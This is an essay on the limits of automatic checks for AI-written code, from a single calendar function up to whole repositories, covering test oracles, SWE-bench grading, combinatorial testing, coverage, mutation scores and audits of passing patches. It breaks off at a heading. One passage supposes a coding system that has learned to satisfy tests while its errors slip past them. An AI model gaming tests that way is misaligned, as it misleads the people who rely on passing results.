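# How Far Automatic Checks Can Evaluate Code Beyond the Single Function

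## What automatic checks decide, and the levels of code they are applied to

An automatic check is any procedure that accepts or rejects code without human judgment. Compilers, type checkers, linters and test suites are all examples. Programmers have long used them to catch mistakes early and with little effort. More recently, developers of AI systems that write code have also used them to grade and train those systems. Meanwhile, the systems have moved from writing short, self-contained functions to making changes across whole repositories (the collections of files that make up a software project) and writing complete programs. A check that settles nearly everything about a ten-line function may settle much less about a program of a hundred thousand lines, though how much less is disputed.

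### One function, five checks

Suppose a team calendar has to show when a colleague is busy. A conference runs from 1 to 5 March, a holiday from 4 to 9 March, and the calendar should display a single busy period from 1 to 9 March. A programmer writes this function in the language Python:

```python
from datetime import date

Range = tuple[date, date]        # first busy day, last busy day

def merge_ranges(ranges: list[Range]) -> list[Range]:
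    merged: list[Range] = []
    for start, end in sorted(ranges):
        if merged and start <= merged[-1][1]:
            merged[-1] = (merged[-1][0], end)
        else:
            merged.append((start, end))
    return merged
```

The function sorts the ranges by first day and goes through them in order. When a range starts on or before the last day of the current busy period, the function extends that period; otherwise it starts a new one. The line that extends the period has a mistake.

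Python's compiler turns code into instructions a computer can run and rejects code that breaks the language's grammar, such as by missing a bracket. It accepts this function. A type checker compares the kind of each value with the kind the surrounding code expects. If another part of the calendar passed in the text "2026-03-01" instead of a date, the type checker would reject the call (in Java or Go, the compiler does this check). It accepts this function too, but it would also accept a version that confused the first day with the last, since both are dates. A linter searches for patterns that tend to accompany mistakes or untidy code, such as an unused variable or a function several hundred lines long, and finds none in this function.

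Unlike these three checks, a unit test runs the function. It calls one small piece of code with a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Given the conference and the holiday, the function returns 1 to 9 March, and the test passes. A test with a business trip from 1 to 10 March and a workshop from 3 to 5 March fails. The function replaces the trip's end date with the workshop's and returns 1 to 5 March, which shows the colleague as free for the last five days of the trip. Keeping the later of the two end dates fixes the error.

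An integration test runs several parts together, in this case perhaps the function, the database of saved entries and the page that displays the result. If the database records the end of an entry as the first free day, but `merge_ranges` treats it as the last busy one, the page will show every colleague as busy for a day too long. The repaired function still passes all its unit tests, because they don't check whether it and the database use the end date in the same way.

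Broader tests take longer to run, though. *Unit Testing*, a chapter of O'Reilly's *Software Engineering at Google*, describes small tests as fast and deterministic (the same code gives the same result each time), so developers can run them constantly as they work. The book's *Larger Testing* chapter covers tests that involve several real dependencies and fewer stand-ins. Google gives these a default time limit of 15 minutes or an hour, and some run for days.

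### Specifications, oracles and two kinds of error

The test with the trip and the workshop works because somebody knew that the answer should be 1 to 10 March. That knowledge comes from a specification, which is a written or implied statement of what the code should do. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) use the term only for an explicit description that others can inspect, such as a requirement or a function's documentation. The calendar's specification is mostly implied; for example, nobody wrote down that a workshop must not shorten a trip.

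A test's oracle is whatever determines which output is correct. Mughal and Bilal divide a test into an input, a program, an output and an oracle, and consider the oracle the difficult part. They also ask where an oracle gets its authority. If a tool had produced the expected answer by running the faulty function and recording the output, the test would expect 1 to 5 March and would keep passing as long as the mistake remained. Such an oracle catches later changes in behaviour but not existing faults.

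People can also disagree about the right answer. If one range ends on 5 March and the next begins on 6 March, one engineer would want the calendar to join them because no free day lies between, while another would want two entries. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) notes that software engineering is partly a social process and that one engineer's oracle may differ from another's.

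A check can err by accepting a wrong solution (a false pass) or by rejecting a correct one (a false fail). In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Cem Kaner calls these errors the miss and the false alarm. His example of a miss is a program that takes ten hours to add 2 and 2 and return 4. A test that compares only the returned number with the expected one accepts that program.

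Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, give the pair a formal shape. Write D(a) when the oracle accepts a behaviour a, and G(a) when a is truly correct according to an imagined "ground truth" that is always right. Then:

- the oracle is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a) for every a it judges, so that it never accepts wrong behaviour;
- the oracle is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), so that it never rejects correct behaviour.

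Barr and colleagues add that an oracle cannot in general be both, which is one of several theoretical limits on testing. Even with a sound oracle, the code as a whole can still pass when it is faulty, because the oracle checks only the behaviour that somebody triggers. The oracle in the test of the conference and the holiday works properly, but the test accepts the faulty function because nobody tried a range that lies inside another.

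### Five levels of code

The questions worth asking about code change with its size. Guides to code review, in which programmers read one another's changes before accepting them, give a fair idea of what experienced programmers look for. *What to look for in a code review*, Google's guide for reviewers, puts overall design first, including whether a change belongs in this codebase or in a library and whether it integrates well with the rest of the system. A summary of Google's guidance in freeCodeCamp's *What Google Taught Me About Code Reviews* includes the question of whether another developer could easily understand and use the code later. The checklist in MIT Open Learning's *Code Review* covers names, duplicated code, and classes or files that have grown too large. Few of these questions matter much for `merge_ranges`, but more of them arise as the example grows.

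For a single function, tests can cover nearly everything that matters. A reviewer wants it to return the right answer for overlapping, nested and empty input, and to run acceptably fast on a long list. Tests can check all of this for the inputs they include. Readability matters little in an eight-line function, since anyone can rewrite it in a few minutes.

A class or module bundles data with the functions that work on it. Suppose a class `PersonCalendar` stores a colleague's entries and lets other code add an entry, cancel one, or get the busy periods. The result depends on the order of the calls. Suppose the class merges a conference and a holiday into one period, 1 to 9 March, and keeps only that period. If the colleague then cancels the holiday, the class has no record that the conference ended on the 5th. A test that adds both entries and cancels the holiday will expose this, if somebody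 thinks to try that sequence. Tests don't show whether the class hides its storage well enough for a later programmer to replace it without changing any other code.

The next level is the repository change, in which a set of edits to an existing repository is submitted together as a patch. Suppose a user complains that the calendar shows her as free in the middle of a trip. One patch could correct the faulty line in `merge_ranges`. Another could leave that line alone and add code to the display page that recalculates the busy periods before showing them. Both patches would pass a test of the page, but only the first would pass a unit test of `merge_ranges`. If the project has only the page test, the second patch could pass and leave the fault in place for the next feature that calls the function. A patch is mergeable if the project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the main code, could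 accept it without substantial rework, and the second patch would probably not qualify.

The whole calendar program has logins, reminders, time zones and shared meeting rooms. End-to-end tests can carry out the main tasks, and load tests can measure response times with a thousand users. The difficulty at this level is often that the specification is incomplete. For example, it may leave open what should happen to a nine o'clock reminder when the colleague who set it flies to another time zone, in which case a test has no correct result to compare the output with.

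Architecture is how a system is divided into parts, what each part hides, and which parts may depend on which. One version of the calendar might keep all its date logic in a single module, while another has a copy of the merging code in each of twenty pages. Both could respond identically to every request, in which case no test of behaviour could distinguish them. But if the team later lets people book by the hour, it has to edit one module in the first version and twenty pages in the second. Maintainability, meaning how easily and safely people can understand and change code later, depends heavily on architecture.

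| Level | What a reviewer wants to know | Can a test run show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Is the output right for overlapping, nested and empty input? | Yes, for the inputs tried |
| | Is it fast enough on long lists? | Yes, if the test measures time |
| | Are the names clear and the logic no more complex than necessary? | No |
| Class or module | Do the data stay consistent whatever the order of calls? | For the sequences tried |
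| | Can the storage change without edits elsewhere? | No |
| Repository change | Is the reported problem gone? | Yes, for the cases tested |
| | Does everything else still work? | As far as the existing tests reach |
| | Is the edit in the right place, without duplicating existing code? | Rarely |
| Whole program | Do the main tasks work from end to end? | Yes |
| | Does it cope with heavy use or a broken mail server? | Only if a test creates those conditions |
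| | Is it what the users needed? | No |
| Architecture | Will likely future changes touch few parts? | No |
| | Do dependencies run only in permitted directions? | No, though a structural check can, once somebody writes the rule down |

### How a repository benchmark grades a patch

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The common format for repository changes comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which takes its tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Users of such projects file issues, which report a bug or ask for a feature, and contributors answer with pull requests, which propose a patch. Jimenez and colleagues looked for pull requests that maintainers had merged into the main code and that both resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They ran the tests before and after each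 patch and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks out of roughly 90,000 pull requests.

Each task has the text of the issue, a snapshot of the repository from before the fix, and two lists of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the snapshot and pass once the original fix is applied. The pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, and detect damage to behaviour that already worked. An AI system receives the issue and the snapshot and must produce a patch. It does not see the tests used for grading, so people call them hidden tests. In the calendar example, the issue would be the user's complaint about her trip, and the snapshot would contain the faulty line. The test with the trip and the workshop would be fail-to-pass, and the test with the conference and the holiday would be pass-to-pass.

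Grading is mechanical. The evaluation program restores the snapshot, installs the project, adds the hidden tests, applies the system's patch and runs the tests. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* describes how all this happens inside a container, a packaged software environment that behaves the same on different machines. If Fᵢ and Pᵢ are the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass lists of task i, and there are N tasks, then

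resolvedᵢ = 1 if every test in Fᵢ and Pᵢ passes, and 0 otherwise

resolved rate = (resolved₁ + … + resolved_N) / N

A patch that the program cannot apply scores 0, and a test missing from the results counts as failed. There is no partial credit. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that a patch that fixes half the problem, or fixes all of it but breaks something else, gets the same score as no patch.

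Two details of the format affect how to interpret a resolved rate. First, the median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, all from test files that the original pull request edited, so a break in a distant part of the project can go unnoticed. Second, contributors wrote the fail-to-pass tests to accompany one particular fix, but the benchmark applies them to every other fix as well. Jimenez and colleagues partly addressed this problem by removing tasks whose tests call a function or class that first appears in the original fix, since nobody could guess its name from the issue.

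Later benchmarks use the same format with different material. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists versions for other programming languages, issues that include images, new features, and longer tasks. SWE-Bench Pro, one of the longer-task versions, gives the system written requirements and a description of the interface in addition to the problem statement. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision of that benchmark, defines a valid task as one where every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails, which applies soundness and completeness to a whole task.

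In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Dan and colleagues note that training environments for coding systems use the same container-and-tests format. An error in a check can therefore affect what a model learns as well as how it ranks.

### Three separate claims

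Critics of test-based grading tend to treat three claims as one: that tests miss bugs, that they reject valid designs, and that they do not measure maintainability. Each claim needs different evidence, and the following sections examine each one.

The claim that tests miss bugs is about false passes. To establish it for a benchmark, someone has to show that patches that passed the tests misbehave, as the faulty `merge_ranges` does when a workshop falls inside a trip. If the claim holds, resolved rates are too high, and more or better tests should lower them.

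Tests that reject valid designs produce false fails, which make resolved rates too low. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a case from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. In the issue, a user reports that a function ignores its `copy` argument and asks whether they have missed something. A programmer could reasonably respond by making the argument work. However, the hidden test passes only if the code warns that the argument is deprecated, using the exact wording that the maintainers chose in a discussion the AI system can't access. Adding tests doesn't solve this problem, and can make it worse if each new test requires another incidental detail. A fuller task description or a less specific test would help.

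The same benchmark can contain some tasks that fail correct solutions and others that pass incomplete ones. Dan and colleagues catalogue defects of both kinds. Unstated requirements, contradictions between instruction and test, and faulty grading environments cause the first error, and weak tests cause the second. The first lowers the resolved rate and the second raises it, so a plausible overall rate can hide many errors of both kinds.

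The claim about maintainability is different because it would hold even for a test suite that made no errors. The calendar with one date module and the calendar with twenty copies of the merging code should both pass. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) reports that a patch can pass every test and still bring unnecessary complexity, duplicated logic, fragile assumptions or higher resource use into a project. Other automatic tools can measure some of this. Sun and colleagues use CodeQL, which searches code for known patterns of security, reliability and maintenance problems, and CodeScene, which scores files for "code health". But these tools measure properties of the text, and people learn how much work later changes take by making them. Systems that pass more tests may also write more maintainable code, in which case leaving maintainability out of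 the tests would do little harm in practice. Finding out requires comparing solutions that all passed, either by asking experienced maintainers to judge them or by having somebody extend them and recording how it goes.

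## Theory: what tests, compilers and type checkers can establish about large programs

There are several theoretical arguments that a passing test run means less for a large program than for a small function. The two best-known apply equally to ten lines of code, so they can't explain why a pass would mean less as programs grow. Arguments about how a program's parts combine come closer to explaining this, but they rest on assumptions that many programs don't meet.

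### Limits that apply at any size

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes, such as "returns the correct busy periods for every list of ranges". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. Correctness according to a specification is a property of this kind, and an automatic check is an algorithm, so no check can decide correctness for every program without sometimes making a mistake or failing to finish.

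Neither premise depends on a program's length. A five-line loop can take a whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and stop on reaching 1. Mathematicians have tried for decades to determine whether this loop stops for every starting number. People have still proved useful properties of some large programs, which is possible because the theorem only rules out a method that works for all programs. A check can also get around the theorem by rejecting some correct programs, as type checkers do.

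The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence also applies to code of any size. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit whole numbers. It has 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, about 18 million billion, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs can try only a tiny fraction of the cases and doesn't know which ones users will need, and any untried case could be wrong. The multiplier is a single component, and `merge_ranges`, which accepts lists of any length, has the same problem.

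*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a function with finitely many inputs can be tested completely. For example, a function that returns the number of days in a month needs only 24 test cases, one for each month in an ordinary year and in a leap year. But a function of two dates within one century has more than a billion possible inputs, so complete testing usually becomes impractical long before a program is large.

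### From correct parts to a correct whole

Dijkstra also made an argument that does depend on size. If a program has N components and each has a chance p of being correct, the chance that the whole program is correct is roughly

P = p^N

Here p can stand for the chance that a component is correct given that it passed its tests. With p = 0.99, the chance that every component is correct is 37% in a program of 100 components and about 1 in 23,000 in a program of 1,000. For a 90% chance that all 1,000 are correct, only about one component in 9,500 can be wrong on average.

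The formula treats faults as independent and counts the whole program as incorrect if any component has a fault. Large programs can contain many faults and remain useful, because users seldom trigger them, and programmers also test the assembled program. So the formula gives good reason to expect at least one fault in a large program whose components have all passed their own tests, but it doesn't reliably predict how often the program will misbehave.

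It is too optimistic in another respect, because it assumes that correct parts make a correct whole. The mismatch over end dates between the calendar's database and `merge_ranges` is a counterexample.

Suppose the calendar has five modules, for entries, time zones, reminders, rooms and permissions, and each can be in any of ten states. Testing every state of each module alone takes 5 × 10 = 50 cases. The whole program has 10^5 = 100,000 joint states, and 50 cases can cover at most one in 2,000 of them. More generally, m modules with s states each take m × s cases to test separately but have s^m joint states. At a thousand tests a second, a computer could test every joint state of the five-module program in under two minutes. Ten modules would take almost four months, and twenty about three billion years.

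This argument explains a loss of reliability with size, provided that the program's behaviour depends on the joint state. If reminders never use information about rooms, their combinations don't matter, and if no module affects any other, the 50 separate cases are enough. The 100,000 is therefore an upper limit, and how close a program comes to it depends on its design. Dijkstra similarly argued from the multiplier that, since nobody can establish correctness from the outside, programmers should structure a program so that they can reason about its parts.

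### How many conditions a failure needs

The number of joint states matters less if most failures need only a few conditions to coincide. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo counted the conditions behind each failure in reports of real failures for *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004). If a microwave oven fails when the power is on "High" and the timer is at 20 minutes, the count is two, and any set of tests that includes every pair of settings will find the fault.

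Such a set is much smaller than the full list of combinations. If each of k inputs has v possible values, there are C(k, n) ways to choose n inputs and vⁿ ways to give them values, which makes C(k, n) × vⁿ combinations. A single test sets all k inputs and so covers C(k, n) of these combinations, which means that covering them all takes at least vⁿ tests. For 20 inputs with 10 values each, exhaustive testing would take 10²⁰ tests. Covering every combination of values for every four inputs takes at least 10⁴, and Kuhn and colleagues estimate about 20,000 in practice, since some overlap is unavoidable.

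The minimum does not depend on k, the number of inputs. In practice the number of tests does rise with k, but only in proportion to its logarithm. Going from 20 inputs to 40 squares the number of full combinations but enlarges the four-way test set only modestly. In the five-module calendar, covering every pair of module states would take at least 100 tests and covering every triple at least 1,000, compared with 100,000 for every full combination.

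Evidence that failures need only a few conditions comes from several kinds of software. An earlier study of recalled medical devices found 109 cases with enough detail to count the conditions. Testing all pairs of settings would have detected 97% of those faults, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. Kuhn and colleagues added 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and again found no failure that needed more than six. In *Our Research Program*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn works, has since reported the same limit across thousands of failure reports.

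Testing only pairs can still miss many bugs. In planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, tests of all pairs found over 80% of two classes of planning error but only about half of the bugs in the engine and the interfaces. Kuhn and colleagues also restrict their conclusion to programs whose inputs have a small number of distinct values and whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. Testers can divide a continuous quantity such as speed into ranges and try one value from each, but this works only if the program behaves the same way for every value in a range.

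Sequences of events matter a great deal in programs that run on many machines at once. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, took 198 severe failures at random from the issue trackers of five such systems, including the databases Cassandra and HBase. Users had met these failures in software that had already gone through thorough testing. Some of their findings favour small tests:

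- 98% of the failures can occur on three machines or fewer;
- 90% need at most three input events, such as a write to a file or the loss of a machine;
- a unit test can reproduce 77%.

Yuan and colleagues looked more closely at the 48 catastrophic failures, which cut off all or most users. In 92% of these, the program detected a smaller error and then handled it wrongly. Simple testing of the error-handling code could have exposed the faults behind 58% of the 48 failures. Some of that code only recorded the error, and some still contained the comment "TODO".

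However, 77% of the failures needed more than one event, and in 88% of those the order of the events mattered. One HBase failure lost users' data only if a machine dropped off the network and returned, started a new log file, and then received new data before another machine took over its work. Once the developers understood this, they wrote a unit test that reproduces it. Finding the sequence beforehand is much harder, because 20 kinds of event allow 8,000 ordered sequences of three, and 200 kinds allow 8 million. The number of sequences grows far more slowly than the number of joint states, but it still exceeds what a fixed testing budget can cover as the kinds of event multiply.

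Both studies also start from failures that someone had diagnosed. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough information to count the conditions, and Yuan and colleagues chose tickets with a confirmed resolution. Failures that depend on many conditions are harder to diagnose, so they are probably under-represented. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff (2016), in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors*, found that "Mandelbugs", bugs with complex and elusive triggers, involve more factors. Even so, the evidence is strong enough to set aside the claim that testing a large program is hopeless because it has too many possible states. A moderate number of well-chosen tests should catch most of the failures that people report, if those tests include faults in the program's environment and someone knows what the program should do in each case.

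### Stating the right answer

Each test needs an expected result, and working out 20,000 of them by hand, at one minute each, would take a person more than eight working weeks. Barr and colleagues observe that researchers have made great progress in generating test inputs automatically, but that this progress does not help to decide whether the outputs are right. They call the difficulty of deciding this the test oracle problem.

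Their survey of 694 publications sorts the remedies by where the oracle comes from. A specified oracle relies on a formal description of what the program should do. A derived oracle comes from other material, such as the documentation, an earlier version of the program, or known relationships between outputs. An implicit oracle needs no description, because some results, such as a crash, are nearly always wrong. When none of these is available, a person has to judge whether the output is correct.

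Derived oracles can reveal faults even when the correct output is unknown. In the calendar, adding an entry should never make a busy day free, and a program can check this rule on millions of random lists. With only the trip from 1 to 10 March, the faulty `merge_ranges` reports ten busy days. After the workshop from 3 to 5 March joins the list, it reports five, which breaks the rule. But a function that marked every day of the year as busy would pass, so the rule is only a partial oracle, and a tester needs several such rules to specify the right behaviour.

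Expected outputs tend to become harder to state as tasks grow. `merge_ranges` has one right answer for each list, once people have agreed how to treat adjacent days. The task "let colleagues book meeting rooms" has a huge number of acceptable results, with different pages, messages and data formats. A tester must either check only what all acceptable results have in common, which lets more wrong solutions through, or choose one result and reject other acceptable ones. The correct output also comes to depend on earlier events. To say which rooms should be free after two hundred bookings, cancellations and changes of time zone, a tester must apply the same rules as the program, and may make the same mistakes. Larger specifications also have more gaps, like the one about reminders and time zones.

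Size alone does not make a program hard to test. A team that rewrites a large program in another language can use the old version as an oracle and compare the two on as many inputs as it likes. A compiler for an established language is also large, but it has a detailed specification and many existing programs to test it on. Large programs with such references can be easier to test than a small feature whose users disagree about what they want.

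### What a compiler's guarantee covers

With a sound type system, local checks add up to a guarantee about the whole program, on every input and in every joint state. Suppose a function declares that it takes a list of dates. The type checker examines the function's body on that assumption and confirms that every call supplies such a list. If all the functions and calls pass these checks, no part of the program can give that function text instead, however large the program is. Tests don't scale this way, because a small chance of error in each component accumulates as the program grows.

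In practice, a type checker's guarantee has gaps. TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, is designed to allow some type mismatches so that programmers can mix it freely with ordinary JavaScript. A larger program may have more of these gaps, but they come from particular type systems and how people use them. In principle, the guarantee can hold for a program of any size.

As a program grows, the type checker's guarantee answers a smaller share of the important questions. If we know that the inputs and outputs of `merge_ranges` are dates, the main remaining question is whether they are the right dates. For the whole calendar, the remaining questions include the order of events, how the program behaves under heavy use, where the date logic is placed and whether users can find the cancel button.

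*To Type or Not to Type* (Gao, Bird and Barr, 2017) estimated how many real bugs type checkers can catch. JavaScript doesn't check types before a program runs, but TypeScript and Flow, a similar tool, do. Gao and colleagues selected JavaScript bugs that developers had fixed, retrieved the code from just before each fix, added type annotations by hand and ran both tools. Each tool could catch about 15% of the bugs. All these bugs had got through testing and review, so the figure understates the total benefit of type checking by leaving out mistakes that a checker would have caught while the programmer was still typing. It still suggests that ordinary type checking can't catch most of the bugs that reach a project's public history. Because the figure is an average over many bugs, it can't show whether the share falls as programs grow.

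Programmers can make type checking guarantee more by putting more meaning into the types. If the calendar used one type for "last busy day" and another for "first free day", the type checker would reject the mismatch between the database and `merge_ranges`. Such mismatches arise where parts written by different people meet, which happens in more places in large programs. Type checking may therefore become more useful as a program grows, even though it resolves a smaller share of the questions about the program. Formal proof extends the idea to any property that somebody can state precisely.

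### Two designs with the same behaviour

For some questions, no amount of testing helps. The classic example is in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972), which describes a program that produces an index. The program takes a list of lines, such as book titles, and forms every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. "Testing Large Programs" also yields "Large Programs Testing" and "Programs Testing Large". The program then prints all the rotations in alphabetical order, so a reader can look up a title by any of its words.

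Parnas divides this program into modules in two ways. The first division follows the order of processing, with modules that read the lines, form the rotations, sort them and print them, and a fifth that runs the others in turn. The modules share the stored data directly, so each depends on the exact layout of the lines in memory. The second division adds a module for storing lines. Other modules call it to get, say, the third character of the second word of a given line, and don't depend on how it retrieves the character. The rotating and sorting modules hide their methods in the same way.

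Both versions print the same index. Parnas then considers decisions that a programmer might later want to change:

| Change | Modules to edit in the first version | Modules to edit in the second version |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in main memory | All | Line storage |
| Packing several characters into one unit of memory | All | Line storage |
| Storing an index of the rotations instead of the full text | Rotation, sorting and output | Rotation |

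Parnas concludes that programmers should divide a system by listing the design decisions that are difficult or that are likely to change, then giving each one a module that hides it from the other modules. He advises against dividing a system by the order in which it does things.

Both versions give the same output for every input, so no test of behaviour can tell them apart. The same is true of the calendar with one date module and the calendar with twenty copies of the merging code. Parnas notes that the two versions could even be identical once translated into machine code, because they differ in how the source divides the work among people. A speed test might distinguish them, but it could favour the wrong one, because the second version will usually be slower if programmers implement each module as a set of ordinary subroutines.

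Static analysis can distinguish the two versions, and so can trying later changes on each. But someone has to decide which dependencies to count and which future changes are likely, and the current specification may not indicate either.

This blind spot exists even in the index program, which one person could write in a week or two, but its consequences are worse in larger programs. "All" means five modules in Parnas's example, and a programmer can edit those in an afternoon or start again. In a program with five hundred modules that share a data format, the same kind of decision may take too much work to reverse.

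### How many passing solutions are wrong

For faults that do affect behaviour, some arithmetic shows how far to trust a passing result. Let p be the share of submitted solutions that are correct, f the false-pass rate (the share of wrong solutions that the check accepts) and a the false-fail rate (the share of correct solutions that it rejects). Correct solutions that pass make up p(1 − a) of all submissions, and wrong solutions that pass make up (1 − p)f. The share of passing solutions that are wrong is therefore

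(1 − p)f / (p(1 − a) + (1 − p)f)

If half the solutions are correct (p = 0.5) and the check never rejects a correct one (a = 0), a false-pass rate of 0.1 means that 9% of passing solutions are wrong, and a rate of 0.4 means that 29% are. At the higher rate, 70% of all solutions pass although only 50% are correct.

The result depends heavily on p, as these values with a = 0 show:

| Share of correct solutions | Wrong among passing, f = 0.1 | Wrong among passing, f = 0.4 |
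|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 4% |
| 50% | 9% | 29% |
| 10% | 47% | 78% |

The same test suite can therefore be trustworthy on easy tasks and nearly useless on hard ones. If larger tasks are also harder, the share of solutions that are correct (p) falls with size, and passing results become less reliable even when the tests are just as good. If larger tasks also leave more behaviour untested, the share of wrong solutions that pass (f) rises too. False fails slightly increase the share of passing solutions that are wrong, because they remove correct solutions from the group that passes. With p = 0.5 and f = 0.1, a false-fail rate of 0.3 raises that share from 9% to 12.5%.

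The table also supports the more hopeful view that better models will close much of the gap. When a system improves from 50% correct to 90%, the wrong share falls from 29% to 4% with no change to the tests. But f depends on the kinds of wrong solution the system produces as well as on the tests. A weak system might make gross errors that almost any test would catch, while a stronger system's remaining errors may be subtler. A system that has learned to satisfy tests may also produce errors that tests are especially bad at catching. In both cases f would rise as p rises, and the improvement would be smaller than the table suggests.

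### Coverage and mutation scores

Measuring f directly requires finding out which passing solutions are wrong. Developers have two indicators that are easier to get because they need only the code and its tests. Coverage is the share of the code that the tests run, often measured in statements. A mutation score measures how many small changes to the code ("mutants"), such as replacing `<=` with `<`, cause a test to fail.

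Tests can reach full coverage and still miss an obvious fault. The test with the conference and the holiday runs every statement of `merge_ranges`, including the faulty one, and passes. Coverage records only that a statement ran, so a test that ran the function without checking its result would reach the same coverage.

*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) compared the coverage of 31,000 generated test suites for five large Java programs with their ability to detect mutants. Suites with higher coverage detected more mutants, but they also tended to contain more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was only low to moderate. A 2021 article of the same title in *It Will Never Work in Theory* concluded from the study that the number of tests has most of the predictive value.

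Other researchers dispute that reading. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), from the same conference, notes that developers seldom choose among many suites for one program and usually want to judge the one they have. Across many open-source projects, statement coverage was the best predictor of how many mutants a suite would detect, ahead of more elaborate measures. Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020) later argued that comparing only suites of equal size is a mistake, because people add tests to raise coverage. Low coverage is informative on either view, since tests can't find a fault in a statement they never run.

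High coverage may mean less for tests of a whole program than for unit tests. Teamscale's *What does Code Coverage Really Mean?* reports an analysis of how often tests detect a bug in code they run. For unit tests, most of the code that ran was also checked. For system tests, which can run thousands of functions at a time, the results varied widely, and in the worst case the tests would have detected only 28.5% of the bugs. This is weak evidence, because Teamscale sells software analysis tools and some of the system tests did about as well as unit tests. The difference is still plausible, because one click in the calendar can run hundreds of functions while the test checks a single line on the page.

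Mutation scores come closer than coverage to measuring fault detection, because a test has to notice the change and not merely run the code. However, mutants are artificial and mostly alter one line, whereas real faults often involve several. *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just et al., 2014) examined 357 real faults from five open-source programs with 321,000 lines in total. Test suites that detected more mutants also detected more real faults, even after accounting for coverage. The study also found inherent limitations, so a high mutation score does not prove that a suite would catch a given fault.

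Faults of omission are especially hard to detect with coverage or mutation testing. `merge_ranges` goes wrong because it lacks a comparison between two end dates. Coverage cannot report a missing statement as unused, and a mutation from `<=` to `<` would prompt a developer to test ranges that just touch, not one range inside another. Benchmarks have the same weakness because a coverage figure or mutation score for hidden tests usually describes the reference solution. Another system's patch may contain branches that those tests never run, or lack a case that the reference solution handles.

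## Audits that look for wrong code passing its tests

Coverage and mutation scores are only indirect evidence of how many wrong solutions a test suite accepts. To check directly, researchers search for mistakes in solutions that a benchmark has accepted. They write extra tests, or run each solution alongside the benchmark's reference solution and look for inputs where the two behave differently. They then count the solutions that no longer pass. This gives the share of passing solutions that are wrong, which is different from the false-pass rate f.

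An audit that adds tests can accept a faulty solution or reject a correct one. As Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, adding tests that a fixed set of solutions must pass can never raise the number accepted, whether the new tests are good or bad. A lower score therefore does not prove that the rejected solutions were wrong, and the audits differ most in how they try to establish this.

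### Functions and classes

HumanEval, a benchmark OpenAI published in 2021, has models write short Python functions and runs a handful of tests on each. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that extends those tests. A language model first generates inputs for each problem, and the tool then makes many variants of them, for example by removing or repeating an item in a list. Written preconditions filter out inputs that the function isn't meant to handle. The benchmark's reference solution supplies the expected output for the rest.

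This procedure would probably have exposed the faulty `merge_ranges` quickly. Suppose it started from the conference (1 to 5 March) and the holiday (4 to 9 March), and one variant ended the holiday on 4 March instead. The function would return 1 to 4 March, while a correct reference solution would return 1 to 5 March.

The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, has about 81 times as many tests as the original, according to the survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023). Another survey, *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023), reports that the pass@k scores of 14 models, including GPT-4, fell by up to 15% on average. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes.

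Liu and colleagues also made a reduced version of HumanEval+ that has 47 times fewer tests but catches wrong code about as well. It has less than twice as many tests as the original HumanEval. The original inputs were mostly poorly chosen, and a few better ones fixed most of the problem. HumanEval is now mainly of historical interest because researchers compare current systems on repository tasks, and the large audits of 2026 leave it out.

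Class-level studies report on the quality of the tests but do not count false passes. *User Centric Evaluation of Code Generation Tools* (2024) reports that the tests in ClassEval, a benchmark of Python classes, run 99.75% of statements and 98.2% of branches. However, *Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes* (2026) reports that some ClassEval tests contradict the methods they test, some descriptions are incomplete, and some tasks have results that depend on the time or on random numbers. Its cleaned version of the benchmark removes such problems.

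*Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) uses an automatic test generator to compare ClassEval with classes from real projects. The generated tests reached 93.2% of branches on ClassEval but 58.7% on the real classes. This suggests that benchmark classes are easier to test than real ones, but the study did not measure how many faults the tests would catch.

### A wrong patch that passed

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a patch that shows what a repository benchmark's tests can miss.

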